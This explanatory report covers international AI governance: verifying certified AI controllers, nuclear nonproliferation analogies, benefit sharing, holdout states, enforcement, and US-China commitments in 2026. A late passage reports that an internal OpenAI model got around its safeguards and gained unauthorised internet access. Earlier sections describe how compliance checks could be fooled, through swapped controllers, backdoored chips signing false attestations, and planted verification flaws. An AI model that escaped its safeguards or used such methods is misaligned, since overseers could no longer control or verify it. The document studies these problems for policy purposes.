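A zero-knowledge proof can hide the controller, but the inspector still needs to see the specification and the world model. Without them, the proof would be worthless to a rival. A state might therefore have to reveal how its reservoirs or power grid work before others could judge its certificates.

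### Is the certified system the one that is running?

A company could get a certificate for a safe controller and then run a different one. Ammann says anyone who relies on a proof needs good reason to believe that it applies to the system in question.

One solution uses a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the controller's file. The company publishes the fingerprint and proves that the matching controller has a valid certificate. When the chip loads a controller, it signs a statement containing that file's fingerprint. The inspector checks that the two fingerprints match.

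This could fail in several ways. The chip rounds its calculations, so it may not compute exactly the function that the proof describes. For ARIA's tools, Dalrymple treated high assurance of an exact match as a "stretch goal". A chip with a hidden backdoor could sign a false statement, and Baker and colleagues list checking a scanned chip against its published design as an unsolved problem. Even if the signed statement is true, it doesn't show that this chip controls the reservoir. The company could have connected the pumps to another computer, so somebody would still have to visit the site and follow the cables.

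### What rivals could safely develop together

Neither side will trust fingerprints and checking programs that the other has built alone. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes the risks of rivals working on such tools together. Joint research might make AI more capable in general, help one rival catch up, expose secrets, or let someone plant a backdoor.

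Governments could probably cooperate more easily on methods for verifying claims about AI, and on shared protocols such as standards for reporting incidents, than on shared infrastructure or joint evaluations. A method for confirming how much computing a company used probably won't help anyone build a better model, while an evaluation of whether AI can help make biological weapons could reveal information that governments keep secret for good reason.

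Verification research has risks. Designing a secure chip together may require each side to reveal details of its existing hardware. A participant might also plant a flaw that would later let it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing verification tools openly and offering large rewards to anyone who finds a flaw, which fits Dalrymple's plan for open-source tools. Rivals have shared safety technology before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

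They discuss formal verification as one method, but they consider it badly underdeveloped for language models and complex agents that deal with people. For now, rivals could more realistically exchange certificates for reservoir controllers than for the general agents that a treaty would restrict.

### Declared and hidden systems

Baker and colleagues point out that a verification system is only about as strong as its weakest part, and even perfect certificates would cover only the systems that states declare. If inspectors caught 95 per cent of violations at declared sites but only 30 per cent of hidden projects, a state that wanted to cheat would hide its project and face a 30 per cent chance of getting caught. Using certificates to raise the detection rate at declared sites to 100 per cent would not change that chance.

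Certificates could still help a little with the search for unlawful projects. If companies can show compliance without revealing trade secrets, they have less reason to hide lawful projects, and inspectors can spend more time looking for unlawful ones.

They could help much more if AI chips couldn't run anything without a certificate. Baker and colleagues discuss tamper-proof hardware that would block forbidden work, and Infobae reports that Foster plans a bill under which each advanced chip would have to verify a licence before connecting. If every chip had such a lock, a hidden general agent couldn't run on any of them. But governments would have to require the lock, so it would itself be a restraint, and whoever controlled it would have great power over everyone's AI. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest requiring several parties to approve any use of such a mechanism. The lock also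 wouldn't affect existing chips whose owners refused to update or replace them, so inspectors would still have to find those chips.

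## Would shared benefits buy restraint? The nuclear nonproliferation bargain

A state has little reason to let foreign inspectors into its data centres unless it gets something in return. The nuclear powers had a similar problem, because a reactor built for electricity can also make plutonium for bombs. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) traces their answer to President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations in December 1953, which set out to promote peaceful nuclear technology while limiting its dangers. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, turned this idea into a bargain. Several researchers now want to copy it for AI, and the leading states could offer verified AI as part of their side.

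### The terms of the bargain

The UN's disarmament office publishes the full text as UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*. These are the main terms:

| Article | Term |
|---|---|
| I | States with nuclear weapons will not transfer them to anyone, or help other states to make them |
| II | Other states will not make or acquire them, or seek help to do so |
| III | Those other states will let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check all their peaceful nuclear material, and members will supply such material only under these checks |
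| IV | All members keep the right to peaceful nuclear energy and will exchange equipment and knowledge as fully as possible |
| VI | All members will negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament |
| X | A member may leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events endanger its supreme interests |

Only a state that exploded a nuclear device before 1967 counts as a nuclear-weapon state. The five that qualify, the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, may keep their weapons while they negotiate disarmament, but no other member may ever build any. In 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely.

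For much of the treaty's first two decades, states that never joined could get many of its benefits without accepting the full restraint. Article III lets a member sell nuclear material to such a state, provided the IAEA checks that material. A government could therefore buy a reactor, admit inspectors to it, and keep a second facility that nobody inspected. The United States closed this gap for its own exports in 1978 by requiring checks on all of a buyer's nuclear facilities, according to *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017). The Nuclear Suppliers Group, to which the main exporters belong, did the same in 1992.

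Article V, which looks odd today, is the closest parallel to AI. When diplomats wrote the treaty, some engineers hoped to use nuclear explosions for civil projects such as digging canals. The members promised to share these benefits at a low price that excluded research costs. But Articles I and II forbid anyone to hand over a nuclear explosive or control of one, so a nuclear power would have had to keep control of the device and dig the canal itself. An AI company does much the same when it lets foreign customers use a model on its servers without giving them a copy.

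### Did the benefits cause the restraint?

The NPT has 191 members, according to Việt Nam News' *11th NPT Review Conference under Việt Nam’s presidency concludes* (2026), and only nine countries have nuclear weapons. But many states had reasons other than the bargain to hold back. Japan and West Germany both had nuclear power programmes and dangerous neighbours, and neither tried to build a bomb. Both also had American protection, so their restraint is weak evidence that offering reactors persuades states to forgo weapons. Other governments may have decided that weapons cost too much, or that their rivals would find out and punish them.

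The benefits may even have worked against restraint. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, found that civilian nuclear aid makes states more likely to pursue and eventually acquire nuclear weapons, even if the aid consists only of training scientists or providing reactors. Miller summarises three common explanations for this link. Trained scientists and plutonium make a weapons programme cheaper. The officials who run a nuclear industry may lobby for a bomb to increase their own budgets and prestige. And a government can claim that it needs a uranium enrichment plant to make fuel for its power stations, though the plant can also produce bomb material.

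Exporters don't seem to have used civilian nuclear aid mainly to reward restraint. Fuhrmann's *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* examined more than 2,000 agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation from 1950 to 2000 and found very little support for explanations based on norms and nonproliferation. Democratic exporters, for example, wanted closer relations with other democracies. If exporters chose their customers for reasons like this, the aid probably hasn't led to much restraint.

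*Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010) contains responses to Fuhrmann's first article. Miller later challenged the wider belief that nuclear energy leads to nuclear weapons. He lists 17 countries that sought weapons between 1954 and 2009. Seven had no nuclear energy programme while they did so, five started one only after their weapons programme, and five before it. Another 28 countries had energy programmes but never sought weapons. So of the 33 countries that had an energy programme before a weapons programme or without one, five (about 15 per cent) later sought weapons. Miller concluded that countries with energy programmes hadn't been significantly more likely to pursue weapons than countries without them.

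Fuhrmann and Miller studied different things, so both may be right. A country that trains another's physicists can't take the knowledge back. But a power station needs new fuel for decades, and a country that imports its fuel may lose electricity if inspectors catch it building a bomb. When Miller wrote, 31 countries had working nuclear power programmes, but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor.

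Imports also give other governments a chance to see what a state is doing and intervene. In the 1970s Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan all tried to import technology that can produce bomb material, and each said it was for nuclear energy. In every case, the United States managed to block at least some of the exports or tighten the checks on them.

But a state can avoid this scrutiny by doing without the benefits. After Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq acquired enrichment technology largely in secret and was probably only a few years from a crude weapon when the Gulf War began. American intelligence underestimated the programme partly because analysts expected Iraq to import a large reactor first. AI inspectors could make a similar mistake if they watched only the projects that receive shared computing power.

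The nuclear record suggests that benefits restrain a state mainly when it depends on them and can lose them. Suppose a breach would gain a state G, other states would detect it with probability d, and the cheat would then lose future benefits worth B. Leaving other penalties aside, the state has reason to comply only if

dB > G.

If the chance of detection is 30 per cent, the future benefits must be worth more than 3.3 times the gain from cheating. Benefits the state has already received and can keep don't count towards this, however valuable they are.

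### Chips for Peace and other offers

O'Keefe, who used to work at OpenAI, proposes that member states commit to regulating the most advanced AI systems at home, sharing the benefits of safe ones, and preventing non-members from developing or obtaining dangerous ones. The United States and its allies would lead, because they contribute more than 90 per cent of the value of the AI chip supply chain. They would threaten to stop supplying chips and software to any member that broke the rules.

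Recipients, especially poorer countries, could choose among the kinds of help O'Keefe suggests: cash, training, cheap access to advanced models, help adapting those models to local needs, and computing power reserved for running them. He wants these countries to help design the package from the start. Some of them feel that similar IAEA programmes fell short of their promises, and China may offer technology with fewer conditions.

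O'Keefe admits that the nuclear analogy is imperfect, since AI chips have many more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium. He also warns that a badly designed scheme could let a state leave the agreement but keep the computing power or models it had received, which would give it the means to build what the agreement forbids.

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) divides the possible benefits into resources for developing AI, access to finished systems, and money. Some are much easier to take back than others. A cloud company can end a customer's access to computing power, but nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. Money is the most flexible for the recipient, who can spend it on hospitals or more chips.

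A benefit also has to be something the recipient wouldn't get anyway. Dennis and colleagues note that people in more than 150 countries have downloaded open models such as Meta's Llama 2. If open models continue to improve, a government may ask why it should accept inspections in return for AI that its citizens can download for free. A coalition would then have to offer better models than the free ones, or something else that free models can't provide, such as computing power.

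The poorest countries may need more basic help first. A $20 monthly subscription to an AI model costs $240 a year, more than a fifth of the average income in a low-income country. About a third of the world's people have no reliable internet access. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) therefore combines redistributing AI's economic gains with technology transfer, training and controls on dangerous capabilities. Such a package would cost a lot, and rich countries have a poor record of paying. In 2023 only five of 31 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, exceeded the UN's target of giving 0.7 per cent of national income in foreign aid.

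Some American think tanks propose offering access mainly to compete with China. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommends using chip exports to make deals with states that haven't chosen a side. CNAS (2025) wants the United States to support useful AI applications abroad, partly so that other countries feel less need for their own frontier computing. This is close to the hope that bounded AI could displace the race. But other governments will notice that an offer meant to protect an American lead doesn't restrain American companies.

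### Which benefits can a coalition withdraw?

A coalition with verified AI could offer a state controllers for power grids, medicines discovered with AI's help, software for defending hospitals and water systems, and computing power. In return, the coalition might ask the state to admit inspectors, prevent chip smuggling and keep unverified general agents out of its data centres. The table compares these offers with a nuclear reactor.

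| Offer | Can suppliers withhold it after a breach? | Does it spread the dangerous capability? | Can outsiders see misuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor with imported fuel | Yes, by stopping the fuel | Partly: it makes plutonium and trains scientists | Often, through inspections |
| AI chips that the state owns | Only later deliveries and repairs | Yes: they can train a general agent | Only if inspectors can follow the chips |
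| Computing power hosted abroad | Yes, at once | Yes, if the host allows training | Partly: the host can check the work |
| Verified grid controller | Only updates and new certificates | Hardly at all | There is little to misuse |
| Hosted drug-discovery system | Yes, at once | Partly: it may help to design toxins | Partly: the host sees the requests |
| Medicines | Only later deliveries | No | There is little to misuse |
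| Defensive software | Only updates | Partly: a tool that finds flaws also helps attackers | Poorly, once the state has a copy |

The benefits that are safest to share are mostly the hardest to take back or the least useful to threaten to withhold. A coalition could stop delivering medicines, but this would punish patients for what their government did. Withholding defensive software could harm the coalition itself, because an agent that takes over a hospital's computers in one country can use them to attack other countries. Dennis and colleagues point out that the United States already shares data with other governments, including China's, to keep satellites from colliding. Defensive software may also be worth sharing without asking for anything in return, because it would protect the coalition too.

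Whether an offer is worth accepting depends on the state. A small country might give up almost nothing by promising never to build a general agent, because it couldn't afford to build one. Its promises about what it lets others do on its territory matter more.

### A verified grid controller

Suppose a country has no frontier AI company, and a coalition offers it a verified controller for its power grid. The controller would prevent blackouts that cost $100 million a year. In return, the country must admit inspectors and refuse to host unlicensed AI developers.

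The deal would be easy to accept if the country had no competing offers. But suppose a foreign company offers $300 million a year to put an unlicensed data centre there. If the country expects to lose the controller but keep the company's money, it still gains $200 million a year by breaking its promise. The coalition would have to add other benefits or find another way to make a breach less attractive.

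The controller would also be hard to take away. Once the country's engineers have installed it, they can keep running it unless the coalition has built in an off switch, but few governments would accept a power grid that foreigners could switch off. A proof that the software contains no hidden switch would reassure a government, but it would also show that the coalition had given up its leverage.

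Certificates that expire are a better way to keep some leverage. As the country adds power stations and lines, the world model goes out of date and somebody has to verify the controller again. New certificates could then be a little like deliveries of reactor fuel, which a supplier can withhold. But this leverage might not last, because ARIA's proof tools are open source and the country's own engineers could learn to use them. The old controller would also keep working for a while, with less assurance that it was safe.

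The controller is much better as a benefit than as a threat. It spreads hardly any dangerous capability, and fewer blackouts may make the country easier to govern and harder to attack. It might help an agreement most by reducing the demand for riskier AI, as long as the country uses the controller in place of that AI.

### Hosted access to drug discovery

Suppose the coalition offers the country's scientists an AI system for discovering drugs, but keeps the system on its own servers. Nobody can yet prove much about how a new drug will act in the human body, so the coalition would have to rely on limiting what the system does and monitoring how people use it.

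The coalition could end access within minutes of a breach. The scientists would keep any drugs they had already discovered, but would lose help with later ones. If the country had built laboratories and companies around the system, a threat to end access could be as serious as a threat to cut off reactor fuel.

However, the country also has to worry that the supplier will end access for an unrelated reason, such as a trade dispute. Suppose access is worth $50 million a year, so ten reliable years would be worth $500 million, ignoring interest. If there is a 20 per cent chance at the start of each year that the supplier ends access permanently, the expected value falls to about $179 million. Easy withdrawal therefore increases the penalty for a breach but makes the original offer less attractive.

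*Sharing the AI Windfall*, a post on how the United States could use AI benefits in negotiations, suggests ways to make such promises more credible. The two sides could begin with small steps that either can reverse, let an international institution oversee compliance, and agree in advance on the consequences of a breach. They could also put valuable resources in escrow, which a side would lose if it broke the agreement. For the drug system, the supplier might agree not to end access until independent inspectors had confirmed a breach, except in an emergency.

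Hosted access would also leak less than handing over the model, but it could still leak some information. A scientist might ask for a molecule that blocks a protein in the body, and the answer could be either a medicine or a poison. The host could examine such requests but might struggle to tell which the scientist wants. It would also learn what the country's drug companies are working on, so those companies might refuse to use a system that a rival controls. The privacy methods that could help with inspections might help here too, if researchers can make them work on such a large system.

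The value depends on what the country can do with the answers. A country with a large drug industry, such as India, could test and manufacture the drugs itself. A country without laboratories might gain more from finished medicines, though these would give the coalition less leverage over the country's government.

### States with money, and the two leaders

Some states are too rich for these offers to matter much. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates can afford large data centres, and CNAS recommends that the United States continue to help them build secure ones, under safeguards that stop them from overtaking it in AI computing. This help is worth more to them than a grid controller, but it also brings them closer to being able to train a general agent. The safeguards would have to keep working after a quarrel, when the coalition could stop delivering chips but couldn't easily remove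 those already there.

The nuclear bargain is a poor guide for the United States and China. The NPT required countries that already had nuclear weapons only to negotiate about disarmament, not to give up their weapons in return for reactors, and the disarmament provision has the weakest record of any part of the treaty. According to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026), the nine nuclear-armed states had 12,241 warheads in January 2025, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026.

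The NPT's members meet every few years to review it, and in May 2026 they failed for the third time in a row to agree on a final document. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, attributes the deadlock to a dispute over Iran. Six months later, Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, still found divisions over disarmament, nonproliferation and peaceful uses. The treaty remains in force, but a similar AI treaty would have a harder task at the start because it would have to restrain the two most capable states from the beginning, and other states might not wait decades while those two negotiated.

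The United States and China could not easily persuade each other to show restraint by offering verified AI, because each can develop its own. *Sharing the AI Windfall* distinguishes sharing benefits from sharing power, in which a state gives a rival something that changes the balance of power between them, such as a say over its most advanced models. China might stop work on such models only in return for a share of power. Otherwise it would have to trust the United States to keep its promise after gaining a decisive lead. A state close to such a lead might also be able to break its promises with few consequences, so the offer would be more convincing if the United States made it early.

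Sharing technology with a rival could also restart the race. Suppose the state that is behind would gain 100 by winning and lose 10 by racing, whether or not it wins. With a 5 per cent chance of winning, its expected gain is 5, which is less than the 10 it would lose, so it has no reason to race. If shared technology raises its chance to 30 per cent, its expected gain rises to 30 and racing becomes worthwhile. Dennis and colleagues report that this happens in some models of AI competition.

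The post suggests offering rivals narrow defensive models instead, for example to protect against biological weapons. These would be less likely to help a rival catch up, and China might value them. But they would do little to ease China's main fear, that the United States will build a general agent first. A promise by the United States to stop its own project, confirmed by inspections, would do much more. If the two governments agreed on that, they could use controllers, medicines and hosted access to persuade other countries not to take in developers who wanted to carry on.

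## What happens when states or firms refuse?

Whatever a coalition offers, some states and firms will refuse it, and others will accept it and cheat. How many of them a restraint can survive depends mostly on what they can build. A hundred states without AI chips could refuse to sign with little effect, while a refusal by the United States or China alone could ruin the agreement.

A coalition can tolerate a holdout if

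D + R < T,

where D is the time it takes to detect a dangerous project, R is the time it then takes to stop it, and T is the time the holdout needs to finish a dangerous agent. Suppose a state needs two years. If inspectors find the project after six months and sanctions take three years to change the government's mind, the sanctions come too late. If export controls first stretch the two years to five, the same sanctions work in time.

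T could be short under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, because it would leave the world's AI chips in use. They acknowledge that a state might then break the agreement and build a superintelligence quickly. If members instead scrapped the chips and the industry that makes them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues would keep the chips so that people can go on using today's AI, and they hope strong inspections and enforcement will make up for the shorter warning.

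Refusals also matter more the longer a restraint has to last. Suppose each capable holdout has a 2 per cent chance each year of finishing a dangerous agent before anyone stops it. With three holdouts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 11 per cent over two years and 70 per cent over twenty. Even a single holdout has a 33 per cent chance over twenty years. So a halt that gives engineers two years to secure the power grid can work despite more refusals than one that has to last for decades.

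### Powers that won't join

China's AI developers are six to seven months behind the American leaders, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, which is close to the estimate by Scher and colleagues. ChinaTalk argues that the Chinese developers keep up partly by training on the output of American models and using methods that American companies have already shown to work. It estimates that they would be 13 or 14 months behind without this help.

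If that is right, an American slowdown would slow China down too. When American companies hold back a new model for six months, Chinese developers must wait six months longer to learn from it. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could probably regulate its own companies without losing its lead, even if China agreed to nothing. This is encouraging for anyone who wants a modest delay, but it helps much less with a long halt. If having no new American models to learn from halved China's rate of progress, China would still close a gap of six and a half months in thirteen months and then take the lead.

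The United States could also refuse. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead over China the country would need before it could slow down, and getting no clear answer. Qian argues that the answer depends more on how threatened people feel than on how capable the models are. Export controls might widen the American lead without making anyone in Washington feel safe enough to slow down.

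The history of nuclear weapons gives little hope of forcing a leading power to stop. After the Second World War, the United States kept its bomb designs secret even from Britain, yet the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites before its first test in 1964, but did not do so.

India, Pakistan and Israel were much weaker than the United States, yet they built nuclear weapons without ever joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. In 1979 the United States cut off aid to Pakistan over its enrichment programme, then restored it two years later because it needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan. American scientists visited Israel's reactor at Dimona during the 1960s, but President Nixon stopped pressing Israel about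 its nuclear programme in 1969. The United States had leverage over Pakistan and Israel, but it wanted other things from them more. A coalition against dangerous AI would be tempted to relent in the same way whenever a holdout was also an ally or an important supplier.

### Host states and firms that move

A small state that hosts forbidden work usually has to import its chips, which gives a coalition more time to act if they haven't arrived yet. The host may also care little about the project. In 2003 Western governments intercepted a ship carrying parts for uranium centrifuges to Libya. A Malaysian factory had made the parts for the smuggling network of A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer, which shipped them through Dubai. Neither Malaysia nor the United Arab Emirates wanted a bomb, so neither had much reason to protect Khan. An AI coalition could probably get a similar host to cooperate once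 it had found the project.

A firm that moves abroad to escape a restraint can't easily move its data centres, even though its model fits on a few hard drives, and it still needs investors. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on Nasdaq in November 2026, and a company that depends on American investors would find it hard to escape American law.

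Governments can also put pressure on firms by restricting their access to customers. In a message to a UN summit in Barbados, President Macron of France proposed requiring companies to accept the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security to gain access to markets. By then, 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the call, as dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reports. Losing market access would seriously threaten a company that sells chatbots in Europe, but not a laboratory whose new host government fully funds it.

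A company's home government can try to stop it from moving abroad. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that in November President Trump said the United States would not let its companies build data centres abroad and announced penalties for those that try. He was arguing for more construction at home and didn't present this as a safety rule, but a government with that power could also keep a company from moving its computing out of the government's reach.

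### Members that cheat

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. By 1992, inspectors had found discrepancies in its account of its plutonium. In 1994, it agreed to freeze its reactors in return for fuel oil and two new reactors of a type less suited to making bombs. That deal collapsed, and North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Other governments had 14 years between the first strong evidence and the first test, and still failed to stop it. If a secret AI project needed only a year or two, they would have to act much faster.

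Even suspicion of cheating could end an agreement. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that world leaders might have to weigh the risk that someone is secretly building a superintelligence against the risk of tearing up the agreement and building one themselves. If they chose to build, a false alarm would do as much damage as a real violation.

Some states did give up nuclear weapons or stop trying to build them. South Africa dismantled its six bombs around 1990, as the Cold War and apartheid were coming to an end. Ukraine returned the Soviet warheads on its territory to Russia by 1996, in exchange for compensation and security assurances. Taiwan stopped its programme in 1988 because the United States, which it relied on for protection, insisted. Libya gave up its programme in 2003, after years of sanctions and the interception of its centrifuge parts.

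These governments stopped when they expected to be safer or better off without nuclear weapons. But Libya's ruler was overthrown and killed in 2011, after a NATO air campaign helped his opponents, and Russia invaded Ukraine in 2014 and again in 2022. A state asked to give up a powerful general agent in return for security assurances would likely bring up both cases.

### How much warning open-weight models allow

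Developers of open-weight models publish their files, so anyone can download, modify and run the models. Many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, so the gap of six to seven months also roughly indicates how long a dangerous ability might stay confined to American companies that keep their models private. That period would be longer if Chinese developers also kept their best models private, and it could be shorter for a particular skill.

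Half a year is enough for three of ARIA's eight-week rounds of building and attacking secure software, but far too little to replace the controllers in thousands of pumping stations or to wait for sanctions to work. A coalition also has to act before the developer publishes its model, because cutting off the developer's chips or money afterwards won't stop people from running their copies. Punishing the developer might still discourage the next release.

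The lag between leading closed models and open-weight ones is a strong reason to get China's agreement early. If Chinese developers keep publishing their models' weights, careful American companies can delay the spread of a dangerous ability by not creating it. Once they create it, they may have only months to prepare everyone else before open-weight models have it too.

### From exclusion to force

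The mildest response to a refusal is to exclude the holdout from shared AI and its products. This has little effect on a state that can build its own AI, so Scher and colleagues would add export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment for states outside the agreement. If those failed, or if a state openly broke the rules, the coalition would try diplomacy, sanctions and visa bans. After that, states could use "other means at their disposal" to disrupt the holdout's AI project.

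Export controls can lengthen T considerably. According to ChinaTalk, each step up in AI capability takes several times as much computing, so a developer short of chips falls behind. But a determined state can build its own chip industry. Trump said in November that he wanted to sell China only older chips and would be content to sell none, though he admitted that China would then make them itself. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that Congress was meanwhile negotiating over three bills, backed by Amodei, that would tighten controls on exports of advanced technology.

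The controls have already brought threats of retaliation. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures in November, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*. China had suspended a ban on selling the United States gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in electronics and weapons, but that suspension was due to expire the same month. A coalition that restricts a holdout's chip supply therefore risks losing access to minerals it needs from that country.

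Chip controls are also a poor penalty for refusing a restraint if the United States would impose them anyway. A penalty gives a government a reason to change course only if the government expects the penalty to end once it complies. Amodei supports tighter controls to preserve the American lead, and that reason would remain even if China agreed to stop building general agents. To use the controls as a bargaining tool, the United States would have to promise to relax them in return for verified restraint, and it might then have to sell China some of the chips it most wants to withhold.

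Sanctions are slow. The UN imposed them on Libya in 1992, over the bombing of an airliner, and Libya didn't give up its weapons programmes until 2003. The United States punished India and Pakistan for their nuclear tests in 1998, but lifted most of those sanctions within about three years. North Korea has kept its nuclear weapons through two decades of UN sanctions. Sanctions would probably work best on a small host state that trades heavily with the coalition and doesn't much want the project. Against China or the United States, they would do enormous damage to the countries that imposed them, so they might not last.

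Sabotage is quicker, but its effects may not last either. Around 2010 the Stuxnet computer worm, which experts widely attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges. Iran replaced them and went on enriching uranium. Hendrycks and colleagues want the threat of sabotage to become a stable deterrent, and they advise states to build data centres far from cities so that an attack would endanger fewer people.

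The evidence on force is mixed. Syria neither retaliated nor rebuilt after Israel bombed its reactor in 2007, but Iraq had responded to the bombing of its Osirak reactor with a larger and more secret programme. Neither state had nuclear weapons. Suppose a coalition believes that a nuclear-armed holdout has a 10 per cent chance of causing an AI catastrophe, and that bombing its data centres would halve that chance. If the attack also has a 5 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war, and the war would be as bad as the catastrophe, the coalition gains nothing by attacking. It would do better to work on making the holdout's refusal less dangerous.

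### Commitments by December 2026

AI companies have recently been more willing to slow themselves down than governments have been to make them. In September Amodei called for developers to slow the rate at which they improve AI. The leaders of OpenAI and other companies made commitments too, which experts assess in the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026). The same month, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models, after an internal model got around its safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. OpenAI said the pause had a competitive cost, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*

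On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. He called the delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But it is about a fifth of the estimated American lead over China. Anthropic is also continuing smaller research projects in the meantime. The company will try waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones, which is less than a quarter of the shortest wait that Amodei wants the law to require.

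Later that day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI's abilities may exceed people's. They also want common standards, so that companies that take time over safety don't lose out to faster competitors. These are proposals, and the accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September is voluntary, so a company can abandon it without breaking the law. The companies' behaviour fits the prisoner's dilemma fairly well, because they say they would accept more restraint if their rivals had to accept it too.

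The United States and China have at least agreed to talk. China's commerce ministry said the two countries held their first dialogue on AI in September, as part of trade negotiations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Trump and Xi then announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The official statements in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) differ slightly on the timing of the next exchange, which the White House expected "by November 2026" and the Chinese government expected in November.

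The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that on 10 November US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met there for about an hour on 19 November, with AI chips still in dispute, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. In its account of the meeting, China promised greater cooperation on AI. The next day Trump announced that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails", but gave no details. He had been reluctant to add any guardrails in September. The summit may have served as the promised exchange, since there were no reports of a separate session that month.

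The incident channel could make refusals less dangerous, though it wouldn't restrain anyone. If an American AI agent accidentally shut down a Chinese hospital, the US government could explain that it was an accident before China retaliated. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says both governments would first need rules requiring companies to report serious incidents to their own government, and would then have to agree on which incidents to share. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most that US-China relations currently allow.

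Other governments want an international agreement on AI safety. On 1 December Hungary's technology minister said the EU should initiate one, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, has asked member states to start discussing a shared framework for managing AI risks. These are calls for negotiations, and most of the countries making them have no frontier developers to restrain.

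### Which refusals defeat the strategy?

A leading power that refuses outright would defeat a restraint meant to last for years. Sanctions would probably work too slowly, and an attack could cause a war as bad as the danger it was meant to prevent. The other powers could still slow down, but not for much longer than their lead over the one that refused. A large state that cheats would be just as dangerous if inspectors found its secret project only when it was close to success. Small host states and firms that move abroad needn't defeat the strategy, as long as the coalition controls their access to chips and acts before anyone publishes a dangerous model.

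Verified defences could make some refusals tolerable by raising the level of ability an agent needs to cause a catastrophe. Suppose that, after governments harden their power grids and water systems, an attacker needs ten times as much computing to train an agent that can break in. If the computing needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, the rate assumed in the treaty draft, hardening adds about 2.1 years to T. That might be enough time to find a hidden project in a small state and persuade the government to close it. Hardening would gain much less time against a leading power, which may be able to afford ten times the computing immediately.

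Hardening software also doesn't delay other kinds of attack, and T depends on whichever catastrophe is easiest to cause. If a holdout could build an agent that can shut down the power grid and, six months later, one that can design a pandemic virus, perfect software would add only six months to T, no matter how long it protected the grid.

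## Joint international development of safe AI

A country that fears losing the AI race might turn down medicines and grid controllers but find it harder to refuse a share of control over the most advanced AI. If rivals built that AI together, each would lose less by giving up its own project, because it would have a say in what the joint system did.

Dalrymple designed the Open Agency Architecture partly with joint international development in mind. In the annex to Kolly and Segerie's post, he argues that leaders will join a coalition more readily if they can see how its members will govern the result, and if everyone would do better than in the race. For a coalition to work, leaders must also believe that the race could end in catastrophe even for the winner, which he thought many already did.

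In a 2023 post, Turan, Collins, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a procedure called Nash bargaining. A program works out what each party would get if the talks failed, then picks the policy with the largest product of the parties' gains above that level. In Dalrymple's early code for two parties, if the talks failed, one party chosen at random would decide alone.

Suppose two powers each value their own favourite policy at 100 and the other's at 0, so the random choice is worth 50 to each. A compromise worth 75 to both gives each power a gain of 25 over the random choice, and the product of those gains is 25 × 25 = 625. A policy worth 90 to the first power and 55 to the second gives gains of 40 and 5, whose product is only 200, so the program picks the compromise.

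If real talks failed, though, the powers would probably race. If the first power has an 80 per cent chance of winning, racing is worth 80 to it, and it rejects the compromise. If the race also has a 30 per cent chance of ending in a catastrophe, worth nothing to either power, racing is worth 56 to the first and 14 to the second. Both then prefer the compromise, as Dalrymple's argument requires. But the program would no longer choose it, because the policy worth 90 and 55 now has the larger product (34 × 41 = 1,394, against 19 × 61 = 1,159). The first power can get better terms because it has less to lose if the talks fail. Dalrymple acknowledged that his architecture doesn't settle who takes part or how much bargaining power each party has.

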